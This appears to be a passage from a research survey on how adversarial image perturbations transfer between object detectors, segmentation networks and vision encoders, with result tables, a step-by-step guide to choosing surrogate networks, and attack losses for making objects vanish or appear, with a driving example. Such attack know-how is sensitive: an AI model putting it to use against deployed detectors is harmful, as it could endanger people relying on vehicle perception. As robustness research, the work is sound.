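Perturbations crafted on RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with the same backbone from 30.2 to 0.34, almost as low as a white-box attack. The same perturbations left Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone at 11.5 mAP. Averaging the relative drops over all 110 pairs of different networks shows how much each kind of mismatch between surrogate and victim weakens the attack.

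| Backbones of surrogate and victim | Same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 96% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 84% | 73% |
| Different families | 51% | 45% |

Surrogates whose backbone matched the victim's but whose task didn't removed 80% of the victim's score on average, while those with the same task but a backbone from another family removed 51%. These averages are rough because the groups contain different networks, but the gap is similar without Mask2Former, the one odd surrogate (84% and 54%).

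Oddly, sharing a Swin backbone with the Swin Faster R-CNN gave Mask2Former little advantage as a surrogate. Its perturbations reduced the detector only to 22.4 mAP, the smallest drop caused by any surrogate. Mask2Former was a poor surrogate in general, and even the white-box attack left it with 13% of its original score.

Transfer is often stronger in one direction. Perturbations crafted on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered the matching Mask R-CNN from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP, a drop of 92%, while the reverse attack lowered Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8, a drop of 71%. The detectors had 70,000 training images and the segmentation networks 7,000, so the segmentation networks may be both easier to attack and less useful as surrogates. Training data can't explain all the asymmetries, because transfer was also uneven between two detectors trained on the same images. Attacks from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet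 cut the Swin Faster R-CNN's score by 64%, while the reverse attack cut the RetinaNet's score by only 41%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget for one surrogate-victim pair. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN removed 69% of the matching Mask R-CNN's score at 8/255 and 32% at 4/255. The surrogate lost 86% and 38%, so the perturbations lost little of their effect in transfer. A better-tuned attack could probably do more at these budgets. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) reduced a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 40.5 to 0.0 mAP on COCO with only 20 steps at 4/255.

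All of these surrogates produce boxes or masks, so the matrix is only indirect evidence about classifiers. A ResNet-50 classifier may share the victim's architecture and starting weights, but it has not been trained on boxes or street scenes. Architectural similarity also may not predict transfer, since VGG-16 was a better surrogate than ResNet-152 for the ResNet-50 detector in Lu and colleagues' PGD results.

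### Shared architecture or shared pretraining

Two detectors with ResNet-50 backbones often share their ImageNet starting weights as well as their architecture, and the BDD100k matrix can't separate the effects of the two. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) separates architecture from pretraining with 60 networks that combine six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. These networks are classifiers that label a face image as real or manipulated, so they don't predict boxes.

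The table shows how many percentage points attack success rises when the surrogate and victim share one property, with the other relevant properties held fixed. The perturbation budget was 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and the second attack averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
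|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Architecture mattered most for one attack and pretraining for the other. The second attack's random transformations may stop it from exploiting details of one architecture, leaving it to exploit weaknesses that come from the data, but Mamede and colleagues did not examine the features to check this.

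In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) also found that architecture alone is a poor guide to whether attacks transfer. They tested 18 general-purpose encoders, all vision transformers, with heads for classification and segmentation. Attacks rarely transferred between encoders, and there was no clear pattern to when they did, although transfer was more likely between encoders of different sizes from the same pretraining method.

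### How fine-tuning weakens the match

A simplified layer shows why shared starting weights help and why fine-tuning can undo the advantage. Write *W* for the layer's pretrained weights and Δ*W* for the change that fine-tuning makes. Ignoring nonlinearities, a perturbation δ shifts the layer's output by *W*δ in the surrogate and by

(*W* + Δ*W*)δ = *W*δ + Δ*W*δ

in the victim. Suppose *W* is (3, −2) and the attacker chooses δ = (1, −1), which shifts the surrogate's output by 5. If fine-tuning moves the weights slightly, to (3.1, −1.8), the victim's output still shifts by 4.9. If it moves them to (1, 0.5), the shift is only 0.5.

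Freezing a layer sets Δ*W* to zero. If every earlier layer is also frozen, and both networks receive the image at the same size and with the same preprocessing, a perturbation changes that layer's features identically in both. Freezing only the first blocks, as Ren and colleagues did, preserves the match in those blocks. Later layers can diverge even if their weights change little, because they receive the accumulated differences from the layers before them.

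Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on three public encoders and measured how well they transferred to versions fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. The fine-tuning either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which kept the original weights and trained small additional matrices in the attention layers. The table gives accuracy under attack on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
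|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that full fine-tuning gave victims almost no protection. Across three pretraining methods and ten classification datasets, the attack caused errors on an average of 93% of images after full fine-tuning, compared with 95% after LoRA. These figures include images that the victims already misclassified when clean. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) also reports that its perturbations still worked after full fine-tuning.

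Perturbation strength probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues held the root-mean-square change to about 2.5/255. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10/255 and took steps large enough to push most values to that limit, so their perturbations were up to four times as strong.

The two attacks also target different layers. Pulfer and colleagues disturbed the encoder's final output, whereas Zheng and colleagues chose layers for each image. They first tried to turn the first layer's feature vectors away from their directions in the clean image. If the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.25, they attacked the middle and late layers together, found the four whose features turned furthest, and attacked those four again.

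The most vulnerable layers depended on the pretraining. Of the twelve layers, the most vulnerable were the first three for MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, layers seven to nine for DINO, and the last two for AugReg, an ordinary supervised ImageNet classifier. So early layers are not always the best target, even though fine-tuning may preserve them better. Neither study measured how much each layer's weights changed.

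### From a pretrained network to its own detector

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a detector and a segmentation network fine-tuned from an MAE encoder, using that encoder as the surrogate. At 10/255, the detector, ViTDet, fell from 51.5 to 35.6 mAP on COCO, and the segmentation network, UPerNet, fell from 48.13 to 15.54 mIoU on ADE20K, relative drops of 31% and 68%. The ViTDet result may understate what a full-image attack could do, because the attack changed only a 448 by 448 pixel region in the upper-left corner and left objects elsewhere clean.

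In the same test, an older attack that uses one fixed perturbation for every image left ViTDet at 35.7 mAP, so an attacker with the right pretrained weights may not need to compute a new perturbation for each image.

However, MAE learns without labels, and none of these studies measures the simplest case, in which an ImageNet classifier is used to attack a detector fine-tuned from it. Gurbaxani and Mishra tested the closest setup, with a ResNet-50 classifier and ResNet-50 detectors, but they used weak attacks and reported no mAP. In the best indirect evidence, perturbations crafted on AugReg caused classifiers fully fine-tuned from it to misclassify 96% of images.

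CLIP and DenseCLIP show that a shared origin doesn't guarantee strong transfer. DenseCLIP's detector is a Mask R-CNN whose ResNet-50 backbone comes from CLIP. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, ten steps of plain PGD on CLIP at 8/255 cut its success rate at finding the right caption from 46.24% to 0.1%. The same perturbations lowered DenseCLIP only from 24.0 to 20.3 mAP, a drop of 15%. Perturbations crafted on DenseCLIP reduced it to 0.0 mAP but left CLIP's caption retrieval at 42.08%.

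The paper attributes the poor transfer to differences between the tasks and to changes from fine-tuning. CLIP's loss concerns the meaning of the whole image, and a perturbation can weaken the match between image and caption without disturbing the features around each object. A stronger feature attack on CLIP might transfer better, but the paper does not test one.

The paper's headline success rates, 89.15% for DenseCLIP and 83.30% for ZegCLIP (a segmentation network built from CLIP), each average the damage to the derived network with the damage to CLIP's own retrieval. The attack also uses 6/255 of its 8/255 budget on the derived network itself, so these rates don't measure transfer from CLIP. The paper gives no result for ZegCLIP under perturbations from CLIP alone. With 2/255 aimed at ZegCLIP, raising CLIP's share from 2/255 to 6/255 reduced the damage to ZegCLIP from 52.5% to 45.8%, so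 the CLIP part seems to have interfered with the ZegCLIP part.

### Adversarially trained backbones

If a detector inherits weaknesses from its backbone, it should also inherit robustness. Adversarial training tries to make a network robust by training it to predict correctly on inputs with perturbations computed during training. Li, Chen and Hu tested whether it helps to start adversarial training in the ImageNet classifier, before detector training.

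The experiment used white-box PGD at 8/255 to attack the classification loss of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC images. The ordinary detector fell from 80.4 to 0.1 mAP. A detector with adversarial training but an ordinary pretrained backbone fell from 58.5 to 19.0. Replacing that backbone with an adversarially pretrained one raised the clean score to 69.7 and the attacked score to 32.2, though the detector still lost more than half its score under attack.

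How much robustness survives depends on how the detector is trained. Training the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate gave the best result. Freezing it gave a score under attack of 30.0, while training it at the full rate gave 21.2, hardly better than the 20.0 of a detector with an ordinary backbone and the same optimizer (AdamW). With the SGD optimizer, the full rate still gave 29.0. An outsider who knows only that a detector "uses ResNet-50" therefore can't tell how much of the original backbone remains.

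The backbone mattered more than the head in these tests. Under attack at 4/255 on COCO, three quite different detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones scored between 25.2 and 27.7 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Replacing the backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, raised all three to about 32. Li and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones. All the detectors in that transfer test had undergone adversarial training, so the result supports the BDD100k pattern, but under different conditions.

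Adversarial pretraining can also reduce transfer from the pretrained network. When Zheng and colleagues used an adversarially pretrained encoder, their attack caused errors on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after LoRA. These victims were classifiers, so the test does not show whether detectors would benefit as much.

### Frozen encoders in many products

General-purpose encoders make the backbone easier to guess. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, point out that relatively few organizations can afford to train such encoders, and that others download them from a few central platforms. Developers can then keep the encoder frozen and train only a small head, so two products with different purposes may contain the same backbone weights, such as those of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2.

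Pulfer and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between tasks that share a DINOv2 encoder. They kept the encoder frozen, trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on VOC, and attacked each through its own loss. With the smaller of two encoders, perturbations aimed only at classification lowered segmentation from 81.4 to 19.8 mIoU, a drop of 76%. Perturbations aimed at segmentation lowered it to 9.2. An attacker who knows nothing about the segmentation head can thus cause most of this drop by training a classifier on the same encoder.

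An attacker can craft the perturbation using only the encoder, without a task head. Turning the encoder's features for each image patch away from their clean values reduced segmentation to 11.6 mIoU and classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) takes a similar approach by disturbing DINOv2's attention, and tests it on segmentation and depth estimation.

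Product developers may find it hard to fix a vulnerability that comes from a shared backbone. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images using the frozen SigLIP encoder. Adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole model.

These laboratory experiments measure how vulnerable particular encoders are. They don't test DINOv3 or estimate how many products share the same weights. Pulfer and colleagues also say that their perturbations don't withstand resizing or flipping, so two products with the same encoder could still differ in vulnerability if they prepare images differently. Segment Anything raises the same issue, since many specialized segmentation networks reuse its encoder.

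### Choosing surrogates by backbone

1. Identify the victim's backbone as exactly as possible. A tester with access to the system can compare its early-layer weights with public ones. Otherwise, configuration files, documentation and the defaults of the software library can narrow the choice.
2. If the pretrained weights are public, use that network as a surrogate. Run an output attack and a feature attack, and try early, middle and late layers, because the most vulnerable ones depend on the pretraining. Choose among them on another network fine-tuned from the same weights, so as not to tune on the victim.
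3. Add a public detector or segmentation network with the same backbone. The task matters less than the backbone, so a Mask R-CNN is a reasonable surrogate for a RetinaNet.
4. If the exact backbone is unavailable, use another depth from the same family. In the BDD100k tests, swapping ResNet-50 for ResNet-101 still removed 84% of the score on average within a task.
5. If even the family is unknown, test one surrogate from each plausible family. Include a ResNet-50 RetinaNet, which was the most damaging surrogate against both detectors with transformer backbones in the BDD100k matrix.
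6. Use the victim's image size and preprocessing wherever the surrogate accepts them, so that a poor result doesn't merely reflect resizing.
7. Report each surrogate's result and the worst one, as well as the average. Mamede and colleagues found average success rates of only 7% and 20% for their two attacks. When they picked the best perturbation for each image, the rate was 64%, even without surrogates that shared the victim's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images. That figure is an upper bound, because picking the best perturbation requires seeing the victim's answers.

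## Which detector families resist transferred perturbations

How well a detector resists transferred perturbations seems to depend more on its backbone than on its family. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO. In their benchmark, this is true of DINO with a large Swin backbone but not of DETR, which has a transformer head on a ResNet-50. Perturbations that cost DINO between 15% and 40% of its score cost DETR about 90%. (DINO the detector shares only its name with the DINO and DINOv2 encoders.)

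### Seven detectors under the same attacks

The table gives each detector's relative drop in mAP, in percent, on VOC 2007 images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together as surrogates, while OSFD used one surrogate at a time. PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation, computed on YOLOv3, to every image and makes detectors report objects that aren't there. An asterisk marks a victim that also served as a surrogate.

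| Victim | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
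| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

The budgets were 30/255 for EBAD, a nominal 5/255 for OSFD and 30/255 per step for CAA.

DINO kept most of its score under every attack, but OSFD perturbations from Mask R-CNN cut it from 89.6 to about 53.6 mAP. In their text, Winter and colleagues report a 27.3% loss for DINO under OSFD, but that figure leaves out this result. Mask R-CNN was probably the best surrogate for DINO because its Swin-T backbone is a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L. No attack in the benchmark used DINO as a surrogate, since most attack code depends on older software that lacks the newer detectors. Some of DINO's resistance may therefore come from the choice of surrogates.

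The convolutional detector YOLOX also resisted CAA and EBAD, losing less to both than Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone did. A tester who ran only EBAD would have rated YOLOX as fairly safe, but OSFD removed 70% to 84% of its score.

### Different heads on the same backbone

FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DETR have very different heads but all use a ResNet-50 backbone. They lost 88.7%, 89.8% and 89.8%, respectively, under OSFD perturbations from Mask R-CNN, which has a different backbone, and 92.6%, 90.7% and 89.5% under those from YOLOv3. Under CAA and EBAD, DETR lost more than FCOS. The transformer head gave DETR no visible protection in any of these tests.

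Nguyen and colleagues similarly compared one-stage and two-stage detectors. They computed EBAD perturbations on four convolutional surrogate detectors at 10/255 and tested them on COCO. With a ResNet-101 backbone, the two-stage Faster R-CNN lost 23.3% of its score, while the one-stage RetinaNet and FCOS lost 23.1% and 24.3%. With only two surrogates, the losses were 15.1%, 15.5% and 14.7%, in the same order. Random noise of the same nominal size lowered each detector's score by about 5%.

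The survey also contains a smaller test, on 500 images, in which seven detectors each served as surrogate and victim. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN removed 19.1% of RetinaNet's score but only 6.6% of FCOS's and 7.4% of DETR's, although all four detectors use a ResNet-50. The DETR result is weak evidence for this conclusion because EBAD had little effect on DETR even when DETR was its own surrogate. It removed only 8.0% of the score, hardly more than the 5.5% that random noise removed in the larger test.

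Detectors with the same number of stages can differ a good deal in their resistance. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LGP, an attack that works on any detector's raw boxes. For each object, LGP picks five boxes by their overlap with the object and five by their confidence, then pushes them towards the wrong size and position and the label "background". LGP has no fixed pixel budget, but a penalty keeps the changes small and mostly on the objects.

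LGP perturbations from a Faster R-CNN had very different effects even among one-stage detectors. With a ResNeXt-101 backbone, FCOS lost 80% of its score and GFL lost only 42%. With a ResNet-101, the one-stage ATSS lost 81% and the two-stage DetectoRS lost 50%, but DetectoRS also modifies the convolutions in its backbone, so the two differ in more than the number of stages. GFL and DetectoRS, which lost the least, had the highest clean scores of the four.

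Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack because each of their features depends on a smaller part of the image. That finding comes from patch attacks, where a small field of view can keep the patch's influence local. A small field of view doesn't protect the detector in this way when the perturbation covers the whole image.

### Transfer into and out of the DETR family

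Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, found easy transfer among DETR variants and weaker transfer to Faster R-CNN. They attacked four DETRs with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, two of them with a modified last stage that gives a finer feature grid. The attacks were FGSM (a single gradient step), PGD and Carlini-Wagner, all aimed at the predicted classes. Their main measure is the transfer rate:

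transfer rate = (points lost by the victim) / (points lost by the surrogate).

PGD perturbations transferred between DETR variants at rates of 94% to 109% on COCO, so they did about as much damage to the other variants as to the surrogate. The transfer rate from DETR-R50 to a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone was 54.8%.

That lower rate still means a large loss. PGD took 32.5 points from DETR-R50, so Faster R-CNN lost about 17.8. Detectors of this kind usually score around 40 mAP on COCO, which would make the relative drop about 45%. On the driving dataset KITTI, PGD perturbations from DETR-R50 cut Faster R-CNN's clean score of 55.3 by about 47%. Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of detectors as a defence, but a second detector that loses nearly half its score would help only partly.

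A weak attack can also have a higher transfer rate than a strong one. Nazeri and colleagues rank FGSM as the best attack for transfer between families because its transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 66.9%, against 54.8% for PGD. But FGSM lowered DETR-R50's score by only 12.7 points, so it lowered Faster R-CNN's by about 8.5. An attacker would choose PGD, which lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 17.8 points, more than twice as much.

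Nazeri and colleagues made perturbations only on DETRs, so their study didn't test transfer from convolutional detectors to DETR. Jayasundara and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that such transfer is poor. The OSFD results show that it can be very strong. The attacks in the Nazeri study may have lost more of their effect when the head changed because they used DETR's class predictions, whereas OSFD disturbs backbone features.

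LGP gives results in both directions. All detectors in this comparison have a ResNet-50 backbone, and the table shows relative drops on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | TOOD (one-stage) | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 97% (white-box) | 74% | 58% |
| TOOD | 65% | 89% (white-box) | 60% |

In the original table, the entries in the row for perturbations made on Deformable DETR seem to be out of order. The first entry, under Faster R-CNN, is 12.3, which is Deformable DETR's own white-box score elsewhere in the paper. If the entries have only shifted, Faster R-CNN and TOOD each lost about a quarter of their scores. Deformable DETR would then be a poor surrogate for convolutional detectors, though its perturbations were the faintest of the three.

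Li and colleagues conclude that two-stage detectors make the best surrogates because they supply better candidate boxes. The COCO results don't clearly support this. Against Deformable DETR, perturbations from the one-stage TOOD did slightly more damage than those from Faster R-CNN, but were more visible. The evidence is stronger on the aerial dataset DOTA, where perturbations from a two-stage detector were fainter than those from a one-stage detector but removed more of a detection transformer's score (62% versus 56%). In the BDD100k tests, however, the one-stage RetinaNet was a better surrogate than a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, so the rule doesn't hold in general.

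### Why transformers might resist

Older detector attacks exploit components that DETR and its successors lack, such as the region proposals that RAP targets or a dense map of scores for possible object locations. These attacks may not disrupt what a detection transformer relies on.

DETR lost 18.4% of its mAP to PhantomSponges, slightly more than Faster R-CNN, even though the attack is designed to overload non-maximum suppression with false boxes and DETR doesn't use that step. Not having the step may still protect DETR's speed, which the attack also targets.

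One-to-one matching may also help DETR resist transferred perturbations. In a dense detector, many neighbouring boxes cover each object, and an attack on all of them may find a perturbation that also works on other networks. In DETR, a single query usually detects each object, and which query does so differs between networks, so a perturbation tuned to one network's queries may be less effective against another's. The same property could make a white-box attack easier, because few other boxes cover the object if the attack suppresses the main one.

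Attention lets every location draw on the whole image, so intact regions might compensate for damaged ones. This should help more against a patch than against a perturbation that covers every pixel. Attention can also amplify a perturbation's effect. Jayasundara and colleagues cite a proof that standard self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, meaning that no constant bounds the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular perturbation will have a large effect.

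These are all properties of the head, and DETR-R50 has them all but still lost about 90% to OSFD. They may explain why attacks on boxes and labels weaken between families, but they can't explain DINO's resistance, which more likely comes from its backbone. DINO has 217 million parameters with Swin-L and 48 million with ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that larger training sets and different training methods may make recent detectors more robust. No test has yet separated the effects of size, training data and the attention inside Swin.

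### White-box attacks on detection transformers

DINO's resistance largely disappears when the attacker has its weights. Yahn and colleagues developed AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) for such attacks. Despite its name, AFOG doesn't target the detector's attention. It learns a map *A* that assigns a weight to each pixel, together with a perturbation *P*:

*x*′ = Π( *x* + *A* ⊙ *P* ),

where ⊙ multiplies the two maps entry by entry and Π enforces the budget. If *P* raises a colour value by 4 and the weight there is 1.5, the value rises by 6. All weights start at 1. At each step, the attack updates both maps with the gradient of a loss that compares the predicted boxes and classes with those on the clean image. Learning the weights made the attack 15.1% stronger on average than using *P* alone.

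Yahn and colleagues noticed that the detector's own attention lost its structure during successful attacks and kept it when the attack failed. Jayasundara and colleagues turned this side effect into the goal. In each encoder layer, DETR computes a score for every pair of image locations and turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1:

*Z* = *QK*ᵀ / √*d*, *W* = softmax(*Z*).

*Q* and *K* are two projections of the image features, *d* is their dimension, and each row of *W* states how much one location draws on each of the others. The attack works as follows:

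1. Run the detector on the clean image and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. Take the rows of *Z* for locations inside those boxes, usually from the last encoder layer.
3. Replace each row with a corrupted target row.
4. Use PGD to change the image until the real scores come close to the targets, measured by mean squared error.

The loss contains no boxes or labels. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of target. For a row with the scores (4, 1, 0), softmax gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. *Dispersion* sets all scores to 0, so each weight becomes one third. *Re-ranking* subtracts each score from the highest, giving (0, 3, 4), so the location with the least attention gets the most. *Permutation* shuffles the scores, and *peak-suppression* moves the highest score to the least-attended location and sets the rest to the minimum.

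The attack changes the attention scores before the softmax because the gradient is stronger there. An attention weight *w* responds to its own score at the rate *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Where attention is concentrated, a loss on the weights therefore gives PGD almost no gradient to follow. On DETR-R50, dispersion reduced mAP to 0.97 when the loss used the scores and to 7.96 when it used the weights.

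DINO uses deformable attention, in which each location attends to a few learned sampling points instead of the whole image. The attack corrupts those points' weights in the same way. The next table gives COCO mAP under a ten-step white-box attack at 8/255, using dispersion throughout. The last column is the relative drop under attention corruption.

| Detector and backbone | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AFOG | Attention corruption | Relative drop |
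|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 98% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 0.93 | 98% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 | 92% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 219.0 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 | 93% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217.2 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 | 92% |
| DINO, InternImage | 241.0 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 5.75 | 90% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 228.9 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 4.12 | 93% |
| DINO, EVA | 1,037.2 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 | 81% |

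Even the EVA model, with over a billion parameters, lost 81% of its score. Re-ranking reduced Swin-L to 1.44 mAP, a larger drop than dispersion caused. Two other transformers did better against AFOG: AlignDETR fell from 51.4 to 18.1 mAP and DETA from 62.9 to 25.6. However, AFOG's vanishing version reduced both to below 4 mAP.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attention itself is the weakness, because attacks on all four targets ruin detection. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the perturbation passes through the backbone on its way to the encoder and also damages the features from which the detector computes its boxes. Corrupting the attention scores while keeping the backbone features clean would separate the two effects. On the DINO models, the attack was often only slightly better than AFOG, and on ConvNeXt it was slightly worse.

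The perturbations also transferred between two detection transformers with ResNet-50 backbones. Those made on DETR-R50 reduced DINO-R50 from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, a drop of 75%. Perturbations made on DINO-R50 reduced DETR-R50 by 71%, also to about 12 mAP. AFOG's perturbations left DINO-R50 at 17.81 mAP and DETR-R50 at 13.20. DINO's head alone therefore does not stop transferred perturbations when the surrogate has the same type of backbone and a related head.

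### Recent YOLO versions, RT-DETR and open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that a user describes in words, rather than objects from a fixed list of classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of them, GLIP and Grounding DINO, with the EBAD perturbations from four convolutional surrogates. GLIP's performance fell by 6.3% to 13.6%, depending on the version, and Grounding DINO's fell by 9.1% with a Swin-T backbone and 6.1% with the larger Swin-B. DETR-R50's fell by 25.5%. Random noise alone reduced the open-vocabulary detectors' performance by 2% to 4%, so the computed pattern added only a few percentage points.

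Nguyen and colleagues see a trend towards greater resistance in newer architectures. RTMDet, a recent one-stage detector without a transformer, fits the trend with losses of 9.8% to 12.3%. But an old YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost only 9.5%, compared with 25.4% for the standard YOLOv3, which was one of the surrogates. A backbone unlike those of the surrogates may therefore protect a detector as well as a modern design does.

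Small objects remained more vulnerable even in the resistant detectors. Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 14.2% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 3.5% on large ones. Part of this gap may arise because detectors usually score lower on small objects, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage of their score.

Open-vocabulary detectors may not withstand a stronger attack. YOLOX lost 12% to EBAD but 84% to OSFD, and nobody in these studies ran OSFD on GLIP or Grounding DINO.

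The best figures for recent YOLO versions are still the YOLOv8 results of Pham and colleagues, whose attack has no fixed budget. Other work uses patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports transfer among YOLO versions up to YOLOv9, and in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN.

RT-DETR, a detection transformer built for speed, appears only in a patch test. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) compared it with YOLO11m on APRICOT, a set of photographs that contain printed adversarial patches. RT-DETR had a slightly higher mAP (0.17 against 0.15) and more detections that survived the patch (1,417 against 1,052), but also more misclassifications (406 against 123). The comparison can't show how much the patches harmed either detector, because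 it lacks scores for the same scenes without the patches.

### Measured and missing results

The table collects the full-image transfer results. The OSFD rows use VOC images and a single IoU threshold, while the others use COCO, so drops are best compared within one attack.

| Family | Victim and backbone | Source of the perturbation | Budget | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | OSFD on Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 5/255 | 89.8% |
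| Two-stage | Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | OSFD on YOLOv3 | 5/255 | 85.5% |
| One-stage | FCOS, ResNet-50 | OSFD on Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 5/255 | 88.7% |
| One-stage | YOLOX, CSPNet | OSFD on YOLOv3 | 5/255 | 84.3% |
| One-stage | YOLOv8m | training loss of YOLOv8x | not fixed | 85.2% |
| One-stage | RTMDet-L | EBAD on four convolutional detectors | 10/255 | 9.9% |
| One-stage | YOLOv10 and later | any full-image attack | – | no result |
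| Detection transformer | DETR, ResNet-50 | OSFD on Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 5/255 | 89.8% |
| Detection transformer | DINO, ResNet-50 | attention corruption on DETR, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 75.2% |
| Detection transformer | DINO, Swin-L | OSFD on Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 5/255 | 40.2% |
| Detection transformer | RT-DETR | any full-image attack | – | no result |
| Open-vocabulary | GLIP, Swin-L | EBAD on four convolutional detectors | 10/255 | 6.3% |
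| Open-vocabulary | Grounding DINO, Swin-B | EBAD on four convolutional detectors | 10/255 | 6.1% |

Every surrogate in the table is a detector. None of these studies tested perturbations from an ImageNet classifier on DINO, RT-DETR or an open-vocabulary detector. They also didn't run the same OSFD perturbations on DINO with ResNet-50 and Swin-L backbones, which would be the simplest test of why DINO resists. If the ResNet-50 version lost about 90%, as DETR did, the backbone would account for most of the difference.

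## Making objects vanish, appear or change label: which goals transfer

An attacker may want a detector to miss the objects in an image (vanishing), to report objects that aren't there (fabrication), or to find the right objects but label them wrongly (mislabelling). An untargeted attack accepts any error. A car may fail to brake if its detector misses a pedestrian, or brake needlessly if it detects one who isn't there. In the few tests that separate the goals, untargeted attacks transfer best and mislabelling attacks worst. A perturbation built for one goal often causes a different kind of error on the victim model, which an mAP score doesn't show.

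### A loss for each goal

TOG derives all its attacks from the detector's own training loss. In the version that Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, this loss *L* has separate parts for objectness (whether a candidate box contains any object), for the box and for its class. Write *O* for the objects detected in the clean image, ∅ for an empty list and *L*ₒ for the objectness part alone. At every step the attack changes the image *x*′ as PGD does, with these aims:

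- untargeted: raise *L*(*x*′, *O*);
- vanishing: lower *L*ₒ(*x*′, ∅);
- fabrication: raise *L*ₒ(*x*′, ∅);
- mislabelling: lower *L*(*x*′, *O*\*), where *O*\* has the same boxes as *O* but the attacker's labels.

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same loss with opposite signs. When the target is an empty list of objects, a candidate box with objectness *C* adds −log(1 − *C*) to the loss, so an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3 and one of 0.1 adds 0.1. Vanishing attacks lower the total to suppress confident candidates, and fabrication attacks raise it to turn empty candidates into objects.

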